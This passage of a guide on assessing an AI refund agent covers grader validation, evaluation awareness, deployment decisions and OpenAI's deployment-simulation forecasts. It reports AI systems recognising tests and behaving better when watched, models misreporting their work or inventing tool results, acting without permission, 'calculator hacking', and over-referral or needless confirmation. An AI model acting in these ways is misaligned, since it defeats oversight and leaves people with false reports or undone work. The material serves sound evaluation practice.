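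A detailed form can lead raters to agree by settling the professional question in advance. If Jafari and colleagues' form had required replies to include an explicit reminder about AI, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on which replies included one, but they might still have disagreed about whether the rule was good.

Agreement between raters also depends on which quality they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view.

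Averaging scores from more raters makes the result more reliable. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert on most of its scales for AI counselling, but 0.79 to 0.84 for the average of eight to ten experts. Averaging helps when raters disagree because of errors, since individual errors cancel out. But if the experts hold different views, even a reliable average mostly reflects who was on the panel.

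The retailer's assessor can find out why two specialists disagree by giving each of them some of the disputed transcripts again a few weeks later, without their earlier marks. A specialist who reverses their own verdict was unsure or careless. If both repeat their verdicts and can explain them, they probably disagree on a matter of principle, such as whether a customer of ten years deserves the benefit of the doubt. Neither the specialists nor a formula can settle that, so the assessor should describe the disagreement and ask the manager to choose a rule.

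### Checking a model that grades

A model can grade thousands of transcripts with one set of rules, but the assessor has to check its grades against specialists' grades first. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians' form to four models. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81, slightly higher than the 0.77 between individual clinicians. A majority verdict is easier to match because it leaves out many individual slips, so the higher figure doesn't make GPT-4o a better judge than a clinician. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

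When each model graded the same conversations five times, its grades also agreed almost perfectly, with values between 0.92 and 0.98. But a consistent grader can make the same mistake every time. The models missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

Graders make other mistakes too. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that they broadly followed human ratings but gave inflated scores. In the counselling study, they often rewarded a respectful tone and a clear structure in replies with little emotional depth. Graders can also raise false alarms. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for sabotage by AI research assistants, and every flagged case they reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

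Even the choice of scale can change the result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to score how clearly models' replies showed awareness of being tested. For the fully or partly trained Olmo models, it scored about 3% to 6% of replies above zero on a scale from 0 to 3, but 57% to 67% on a scale from 0 to 100. For the untuned versions of Olmo, the two scales agreed on 86% to 91% of replies, but kappa was only about 0.09, a more extreme case of the problem in the 200 transcripts. The instructions for the short scale told the grader to choose the lower score when in doubt, which may explain part of the gap.

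Reading a random sample of the transcripts that a grader passed is worthwhile, but it may not reveal how many problems the grader misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies mislead a customer, and the grader catches 40. The other ten are among the more than 900 replies that it passed. Someone who reads 100 of those at random has a nearly one-in-three chance of finding none of the ten.

The assessor should also collect perhaps 50 replies that specialists agree are misleading, mix them with good ones, and count how many of the misleading replies the grading model catches. If it catches 40, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. The assessor can then use this rate to correct for missed cases. If the grading model finds 40 misleading replies in the real test, and a clerk confirms that they are misleading, the likely total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The assessor needs to repeat this check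 whenever the grading model, its instructions or its scale changes.

### When the system recognises the test

The errors discussed so far would occur even if the agent behaved the same whether or not it was being tested. Evaluation awareness, where an agent recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, could bias every run in the same direction, and more runs would not correct that bias.

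Researchers measure whether a model can tell it is being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about tests, by asking it afterwards, or by looking for a signal in its internal activity. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used the second method, showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model from each of three large developers scored highest in its family.

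Whether a model identifies a task as a test depends on how it is asked. When researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from GDPval, it almost never identified them as a test, but when they asked where the tasks came from, it usually did. Models may also recognise a benchmark's format more than the fact that they are being tested. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated the two, the best open model's score fell to 0.622.

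A model's remarks about tests are an even less certain guide to whether it has noticed them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An assessor who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

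Reading a model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention the subject in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign also worked badly in tasks with tools, which are the most like refund work. In one set of these tasks, the model printed the sign in only 0.4% of runs, even when told in its instructions that it was in an evaluation.

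Some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Weakening those features may have impaired more than the model's ability to recognize tests, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that recognition. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

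The retailer's 1% bound, based on 300 independent clean runs, assumes that the agent treats customers as it treats testers. If the agent recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved well in them because of that, only the other 150 runs are evidence, and the bound rises to 2%. If it recognised all of them, the test gives no bound on its behaviour with customers.

### The case that recognition matters less

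Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion of being tested doesn't harm the test if it comes from the unusual nature of the task, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. For example, a demand for $350 in an emergency late on a Saturday may seem contrived to the agent even when a real customer makes it. The argument doesn't cover suspicion that comes from clues found only in the test, such as every customer living on the same invented street.

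Recognising a test also doesn't always push behaviour in the same direction. Donnelly and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, strengthening or weakening a model's sense of being tested had effects that differed between models in size and direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a possible reason in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its limits. An agent that thinks the retailer is testing its helpfulness might therefore overpay more in the test than it would at work.

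This evidence is a good reason not to assume that every clean result is false. It doesn't show that recognition leaves behaviour unchanged, and it comes from a few models in other kinds of work, so the assessor still has to test the refund agent itself.

The assessor can run the over-limit cases twice, once unchanged and once with the agent told in its instructions that this is a test. If the agent makes 12 unauthorised refunds in 300 ordinary runs and none in 300 runs with the notice, it clearly behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Equal results are less informative, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. The assessor can then show the same model a mix of test and real transcripts in a new session and ask in several ways which are tests.

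If the model can tell tests from real use, the assessor should look for the clues and remove them. Souly and colleagues did this by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the best of their models could then distinguish tests from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than realistic surroundings. The retailer's tests therefore need a believable reason for each refund as well as believable names and order numbers.

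The easiest way to get both is to reuse old requests from the log, with the personal details replaced. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real conversations and found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they did in actual use. The log may contain no emergencies at $350, though. In that case, the assessor will have to write them and accept that the agent may recognize some of them as tests.

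## Turning the results into a decision

Once the results are checked, the manager can decide whether to deploy the refund agent for each part of the role. The agent may be fit for one part and unfit for another, so a single yes or no would discard much of the evidence.

### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent has a serious fault that no repair or limit contains | It pays on forged approvals, and the vendor can't stop it |
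| Approve for fewer tasks | The faults lie in one kind of task or one permission | Staff keep the 600 mixed orders |
| Approve with human review | A person can catch the errors faster than they could do the work | A clerk confirms each payment before it goes out |
| Run a pilot | The tests went well but left out conditions that occur at work | The agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests over a month |
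| Approve in full | The agent meets every requirement for the whole role | It works alone up to $200 |

Suppose a request costs $4 to handle by hand and $0.50 with the agent. If the agent handles all 10,000 requests, the retailer saves $35,000 a month. Leaving the 600 mixed orders with staff reduces the saving only to $32,900. If a clerk instead checks every request, and a check takes half as long as doing the work, each check costs $2 and the saving falls to $15,000, before counting the cost of redoing bad cases. When the faults are concentrated in one task, it is therefore much cheaper to leave that task with staff than to check everything, provided that ordinary software can recognise a mixed order before the agent gets it.

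Review also works only if the clerks notice the errors. The assessor can test this by slipping 50 wrong payments into the queue and counting how many the clerks stop.

A pilot needs an end date and a written rule for stopping early, because without them it tends to become a full deployment that nobody decided to approve.

### Minimum requirements and total scores

If the manager has to choose between agents, they can combine the scores more consistently with a formula than by overall impression, but a simple total can hide a serious fault. Suppose agent A gets 92% of refund amounts right and never exceeds its authority. Agent B gets 96% of amounts right but makes 120 unauthorised refunds in 4,800 over-limit runs, as in the behavioural test, so it respects the limit in 97.5% of them. That percentage looks excellent, and with equal weights B scores 96.75 to A's 96, so B ranks first despite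 its unauthorised refunds.

Minimum requirements prevent this. An agent must meet each one regardless of its other scores. For example, its unauthorised payment rate might have to be below 1% in every combination of conditions. The formula then ranks only the agents that meet all the minimums.

A large enough saving can outweigh a few small unauthorised refunds, because the retailer can measure how often they happen, the amount is capped, and the retailer bears the loss itself. This argument is much weaker when the failure rate is poorly known or when somebody else is harmed, such as a customer whose address reaches a violent former partner. High capability can also make a bad tendency more harmful. An agent that is good at working around awkward software may also be good at getting around a spending limit, and staff are likely to give more work to an agent that does most of it well, and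 to check that work less.

Minimums also have a drawback, because good agents sometimes fail them by bad luck. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 independent runs without one. If the retailer sets three such requirements, the chance of passing all three is about 41%. The retailer should therefore set minimums only for the few errors it could not tolerate.

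Using more runs and allowing a few failures also helps. Three failures or fewer in 773 independent runs support the same 1% bound as no failures in 300, and the good agent would pass that test 99% of the time. The assessor has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs after each failure until the agent passes would invalidate the confidence level.

### One result and two permissions

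Where to set a minimum depends on what an error costs. Suppose the assessor drew 300 requests at random from the log, and the agent made no wrongful refunds and disclosed no customer's record to anyone else. With 95% confidence, each error occurs in at most about 1% of requests. A wrongful refund costs $80. A disclosure cost $5,000 in the role analysis, which included only compensation and staff time. Suppose legal fees and lost customers bring that to $50,000.

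| | Wrongful refunds | Disclosed records |
|---|---|---|
| Most errors in 10,000 requests, at 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of one error | $80 | $50,000 |
| Largest monthly loss | $8,000 | $5,000,000 |

Even in the worst case, $27,000 of the $35,000 monthly saving remains after wrongful refunds. The extra cost is probably lower than that case assumes, since clerks also make wrongful refunds. The evidence therefore supports letting the agent pay refunds, but the same 300 runs don't justify giving it access to customer records, because that could lead to a loss of $5 million, more than 140 times the monthly saving.

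The 300 runs can't rule out a $5 million loss, though that figure is not a forecast and the agent may never disclose anything. For the possible loss to stay within the remaining $27,000, the agent would have to disclose a record less than once in about 18,500 requests. Showing that would take roughly 55,000 clean runs, about as many requests as the retailer logs in five and a half months.

Changing the permission would be quicker. If the software opens only the logged-in customer's record, and shows the agent the order but not the address, the protection no longer depends on how the agent tends to behave, and an engineer can check it like any other software.

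The retailer can also test more directly how the agent handles people trying to get someone else's details. If 20 people a month try this, and the agent resists 300 independent attempts in testing, the 1% bound applies to those 20 attempts and the possible loss falls to $10,000 a month. This figure excludes accidental disclosures, such as when two customers have the same name, and holds only if attempts stay at 20 a month.

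The case for refunds is also less secure than it looks, because it holds only if the rate of wrongful refunds stays below about 4.4%. If the 300 runs had been 60 situations, each worded five ways, the cautious upper bound on that rate would be 4.9% and the possible loss would be $39,200, which is more than the saving.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking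 permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model had stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6.1 Astra regressed in an area the company had only just improved. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI may have given GPT-6.1 Astra similar tests, but neither Mint nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports any scores or a pass mark. Jain told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not say what the bar was.

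OpenAI let two bad tendencies outweigh better work, which is how a minimum requirement works. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The retailer faces the same trade-off. An agent could meet the first minimum by passing every claim to staff, so the retailer needs a second minimum for the share of valid claims that the agent pays without passing them to staff.

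The decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier concerned other models.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to the new system card, quoted in thezvi's newsletter commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its own work. That is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests.

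OpenAI may have repaired most of the problem, or it may have accepted a fault similar to the one it refused to accept in September. Outsiders can't tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, OpenAI says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it reaches customers.

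Developers may withhold more models from release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt.

OpenAI had also used a milder option, which was to approve a model for fewer tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. This let other customers have the model sooner.

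### Grok and the US government's AI platform

OpenAI was judging its own product for general release. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, was in a position more like the retailer's. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that offered xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per agency. It also runs USAi, a platform where government staff can try AI models from several companies. After the agreement, GSA still had not added Grok to USAi because the agency's internal safety testing was unfinished, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*.

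GSA's procedure resembles a structured assessment. Whitman, a GSA official, told FedScoop that the agency approves families of models if they pass its sets of evaluations. Whitman said the results go to a safety board, which considers whether the models' behaviour meets its standards.

GSA described this as a delay rather than a refusal, telling FedScoop that a model's absence from the platform "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". The assessment was also for general office use, which is much broader than a refund desk. And it controlled only one way of getting the model. Federal agencies were still using Grok, according to an essay in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, which argues that the government should suspend it. The retailer could have the same problem if its manager refuses the refund agent and the marketing department then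 buys it to answer customers' emails. The manager should therefore report a refusal to whoever approves software for the whole company.

### What the report to the manager should contain

The manager may have only ten minutes for the assessor's report, so the recommendation belongs on the first page, with the reasons after it. For the refund agent, it might read: "Let the agent handle refunds of up to $200 for plain returns. Keep mixed orders with staff. Do not give the agent access to customers' addresses. This approval ends on June 30 or when the vendor changes the system."

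| Part | What it records | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Exact model version, instructions, tools, memory and permissions, with dates | The full text of the instructions, and whether the payment tool blocks refunds above $200 |
| Results | Each requirement, with the number of runs and failures | No wrongful refund in 300 randomly drawn requests |
| Uncertainty | The range for each rate, and the assumptions behind it | At most 1% if the runs were independent; the agent may have recognised some as tests |
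| Not tested | Situations and permissions that the tests left out, including any access the vendor refused | Messages in Spanish, edited photos, a closed hand-over queue |
| Conditions | What has to stay true for the recommendation to hold | Staff answer the hand-over queue at all hours |
| Changes that end the approval | Events after which the results no longer apply | A new model version, a tool for issuing vouchers |

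The list of untested situations is the easiest part to leave out, because there are no results to put in it. But a manager who reads that the agent "passed all tests" may assume that the tests covered Spanish. The assessor can write most of the list by marking every task, permission and user group in the role analysis that has no test case.

Each condition also needs a named person responsible for it. If approval depends on staff answering the queue on Saturday night, the manager should know who writes the Saturday rota.

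### When an approval ends

An approval covers only the system that the assessor tested. A new model version, even one that the vendor calls an improvement, ends the approval. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more capable than its predecessor but behaved worse. A new tool can let the agent get around an existing limit. If the agent can now issue vouchers, it can give a customer $350 without using the payment tool. A change in the instructions can alter how the agent treats its limit, and new users, such as business customers with $5,000 orders, make requests that the tests did not include.

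The contract should require the vendor to announce such changes, perhaps two weeks ahead, and to keep the old version running until the retailer has tested the new one. If the vendor changes the system without warning, a clerk can go back to reviewing the agent's work, which loses part of the saving but keeps the desk open.

A repeat test costs much less than the original because the cases, scoring rules and copy of the payment tool already exist. Software can score the over-limit and disclosure cases overnight, so those two sets should run again after every change. Clerks need to grade the ambiguous cases again only if the model or the instructions change. Vendors may edit instructions every week, so it would be reasonable to collect minor edits and test them together once a month before they go live.

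An approval should also have an end date, because the customers may change even if the system doesn't. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under European rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists scheduled evaluations, including after deployment, among the features that developers' policies share. Six months seems a sensible first interval for the refund desk too, though no study has established the best one.

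### Who answers for the decision

The manager is responsible for the decision, the assessor for the accuracy of the report, and the vendor for disclosing known faults and changes. If the manager could blame the assessor for a bad approval, the assessor would have a reason to recommend refusal every time. If nobody at the retailer were responsible for the decision, the retailer would probably base it on the saving of $35,000 a month.

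OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work in a similar way. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The retailer can do the same on a small scale, with the finance director or the head of data protection in place of the board committee. That person should not earn a bonus from the refund desk's savings.

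The decision to accept a possible loss should belong to someone who could approve spending the same amount. A manager who may spend $20,000 without further approval should not be able to accept a possible loss of $5 million by ticking a box that gives the agent access to records. A manager who departs from the assessor's recommendation, whether to be stricter or more lenient, should write down the reason before the agent starts work.

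These arrangements still leave the decision to the company that profits from it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) accepts that OpenAI seems to have decided well but objects that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A refund agent is far less dangerous, but the objection applies to its access to records, because a disclosure would harm customers, who have no part in the decision. The retailer could at least tell customers that an AI system handles refunds, explain what it can see, and let them ask for a clerk instead.

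## Checking the assessment against behaviour in use

The assessor's report is a forecast of how the refund agent will behave once the manager approves it. The assessor may have predicted that the agent will get a fifth of mixed orders wrong, or that it will hardly ever pay more than $200 without approval. After a month of real requests, the retailer can check whether those predictions were right. The result helps the manager decide what to do with this agent and how far to trust the same tests on the vendor's next version. Without this check, a test can look sound for a long time, as the questionnaires did until researchers compared the answers with behaviour.

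### Writing a forecast that can turn out wrong

Predictive validation means recording a forecast before the system is deployed, then measuring the same things in the same way during use and comparing the figures. An assessor who wrote that the agent "may struggle with some mixed orders" can claim to have been right whatever happens. The assessor should therefore send the manager a dated file before launch that gives a predicted number and a range for each kind of error.

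The wider the forecast's range, the harder it is to test against results in use. Suppose the agent got 12 of 60 mixed orders and 1 of 60 plain returns wrong in the work sample. For the 600 mixed orders that arrive each month, the 95% range is about 70 to 190 wrong refunds, so a count of 250 would show that the forecast had failed. For the 7,400 plain returns, the range is about 20 to 660. Almost any result would fall within it, so the assessor would need to test more plain returns to make a forecast worth checking.

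The retailer can easily measure errors differently after launch without noticing. During the test, software compared each refund with the correct amount. Once the agent is in use, the retailer may learn of mistakes mainly from complaints, and a customer who receives $20 too much seldom complains. The error rate would then seem to fall even if the agent behaved as before. To avoid this, staff can recalculate a random sample of live refunds using the test's rules.

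The forecast also needs a rival, because a forecast can be close to the truth and still tell the manager nothing new. The obvious rival is to assume that the new agent will make as many errors as the old one. A standard way to compare two forecasts is to ask how surprising the results were under each:

loss = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)].

Here N is the number of refunds checked, K is the number that were wrong, and p is the forecast error rate. A lower loss means the forecast fits the results better. Suppose the assessor forecasts an error rate of 1%, the old agent's rate was 3%, and staff find 12 errors in 1,000 refunds. The loss is 65.2 for the assessor's forecast and 72.2 for the assumption of no change. The difference of 7 means this result was about 1,000 times as likely under the assessor's forecast. A forecast of exactly zero has an infinite loss as soon as one error occurs,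 so it is a bad forecast even for a very careful agent.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried this on a large scale with its own chat models. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model with fixed instructions then counted the replies that showed misbehaviour, and an automated audit searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The rate of misbehaviour in the new replies was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to measure the actual rate.

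The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply best to ordinary chat.

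The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate, sexual material or encouragement of a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are failures of honesty or effort, such as inventing a tool's results, falsely claiming to have finished work, or asking for needless confirmation.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers applied the method retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation after the release, filed new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts after deployment, but before seeing the outcomes.

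### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model.

A developer deciding on a release first wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The simulation and the difficult prompts can be compared on nine kinds of harmful content. For these, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

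Much of the gap of 12 to 7 comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, but the rate in use changed by a factor of 2.5 or more each time. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method was much better than chance, with 8 and 9 right out of 14.

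OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. They are useful for showing whether a model has improved on known weak points, but a buyer shouldn't read them as a forecast of error rates in daily work.

The simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour will occur. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of the correlation comes from common misbehaviours tending to stay common. The figures that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

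The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
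| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results is impressive, because the rate had tripled and the simulation came within 5% of the new rate. But the simulation also predicted that made-up facts would fall by half, and they became more common. It failed the study's main registered test because, by the scoring rule given above, it did not do better on average than the assumption of no change (p = 0.66), although it did better for 11 of the 20 kinds.

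The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is encouraging, since large changes matter most. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't rely on the simulation only for those.

The simulation forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had favoured their method. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not clearly better than those of either alternative method. Readers can see all this because the researchers registered their plans and published each stage.

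### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as if it came from a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. Instead it rose to 35.2, about three times the earlier rate and 21 times the prediction.

A forecast like this can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate the two causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in real conversations that people had had with it. This ruled out the first cause, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulation and the real service explained most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst remaining error would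 have been about 2.5-fold.

The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later releases can show how much the fix helped. OpenAI has continued with the general approach, and its GPT-5.5 system card again includes pre-release estimates of harmful content in conversations that resemble real use.

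Rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model. For a typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The retailer should expect something similar after Christmas, when customers return gifts without receipts, and should compare the agent's January rates with the clerks' January rates rather than with rates from November.

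The audit for unlisted misbehaviour had one success. The researchers established in hindsight that it would have revealed calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for rarer behaviour.

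### A developer grading its own models

A GPT-5 model did the grading for both the forecasts and the outcomes. OpenAI had validated these graders earlier, but using the same one for both can hide its mistakes. If the grader misses half of all invented tool results, the forecast and the outcome will both be half the true rate and still match. The study therefore shows how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts, but not whether users would call the same replies dishonest. The retailer could check that for its own agent by having clerks read a sample of replies from before launch and another from after it.

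For misbehaviour involving deception, the grader also read the model's private reasoning. A future model that reasoned less openly could therefore look more honest in both the forecast and the outcome.

OpenAI was also studying its own products. It chose the 20 categories and built the simulation, and outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the conversations are private. Its researchers did publish a failed main test and a 21-fold error, which makes it less likely that they reported only favourable results.

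Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this check with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat results also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Without access to the models' reasoning, the average error for deceptive and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

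These figures come from comparing old ChatGPT conversations with new ones, so they may not hold for other companies' models, and they don't cover refund requests. The retailer's log is smaller, but it comes from the shop where the system will work, and the vendor doesn't have it.

### Realistic tests and simulated tools

Replaying real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Many of the conventional tests were recognisable from exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name. In tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, it reasoned about who might be checking its work, or what they wanted, in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use.

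In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The comparison doesn't test for this.

Agents that use tools are harder to test, because a tester can't safely let an unapproved agent use live systems. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own staff had used a coding agent.

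The model that simulated the tools had the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command. It also had the code as it stood at the time, a store of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. To test the realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

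When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this way, its rates of misconduct were close to the real ones. The study also forecasts how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, which is the case closest to a refund agent. These forecasts are the least validated because the study doesn't compare them with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

The retailer's version is simpler because the agent has only a few tools. The main difficulty is that order records change after the customer writes. If the agent receives an October request with today's order record, it will see that a clerk has already paid the refund and will correctly refuse to pay again. An engineer therefore has to restore each record to its state when the customer wrote.

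### When people are part of the system

OpenAI's simulation replaces one reply and stops, so it can't show what users do next. The researchers report that simulating longer exchanges didn't improve their estimates in early trials. But in work where the result depends on the user's next step, a one-reply simulation could miss most of the problem.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read a scenario as if it had happened to them. Some then consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control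 group used whatever they would normally use at home.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

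In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, many users didn't put it in their answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

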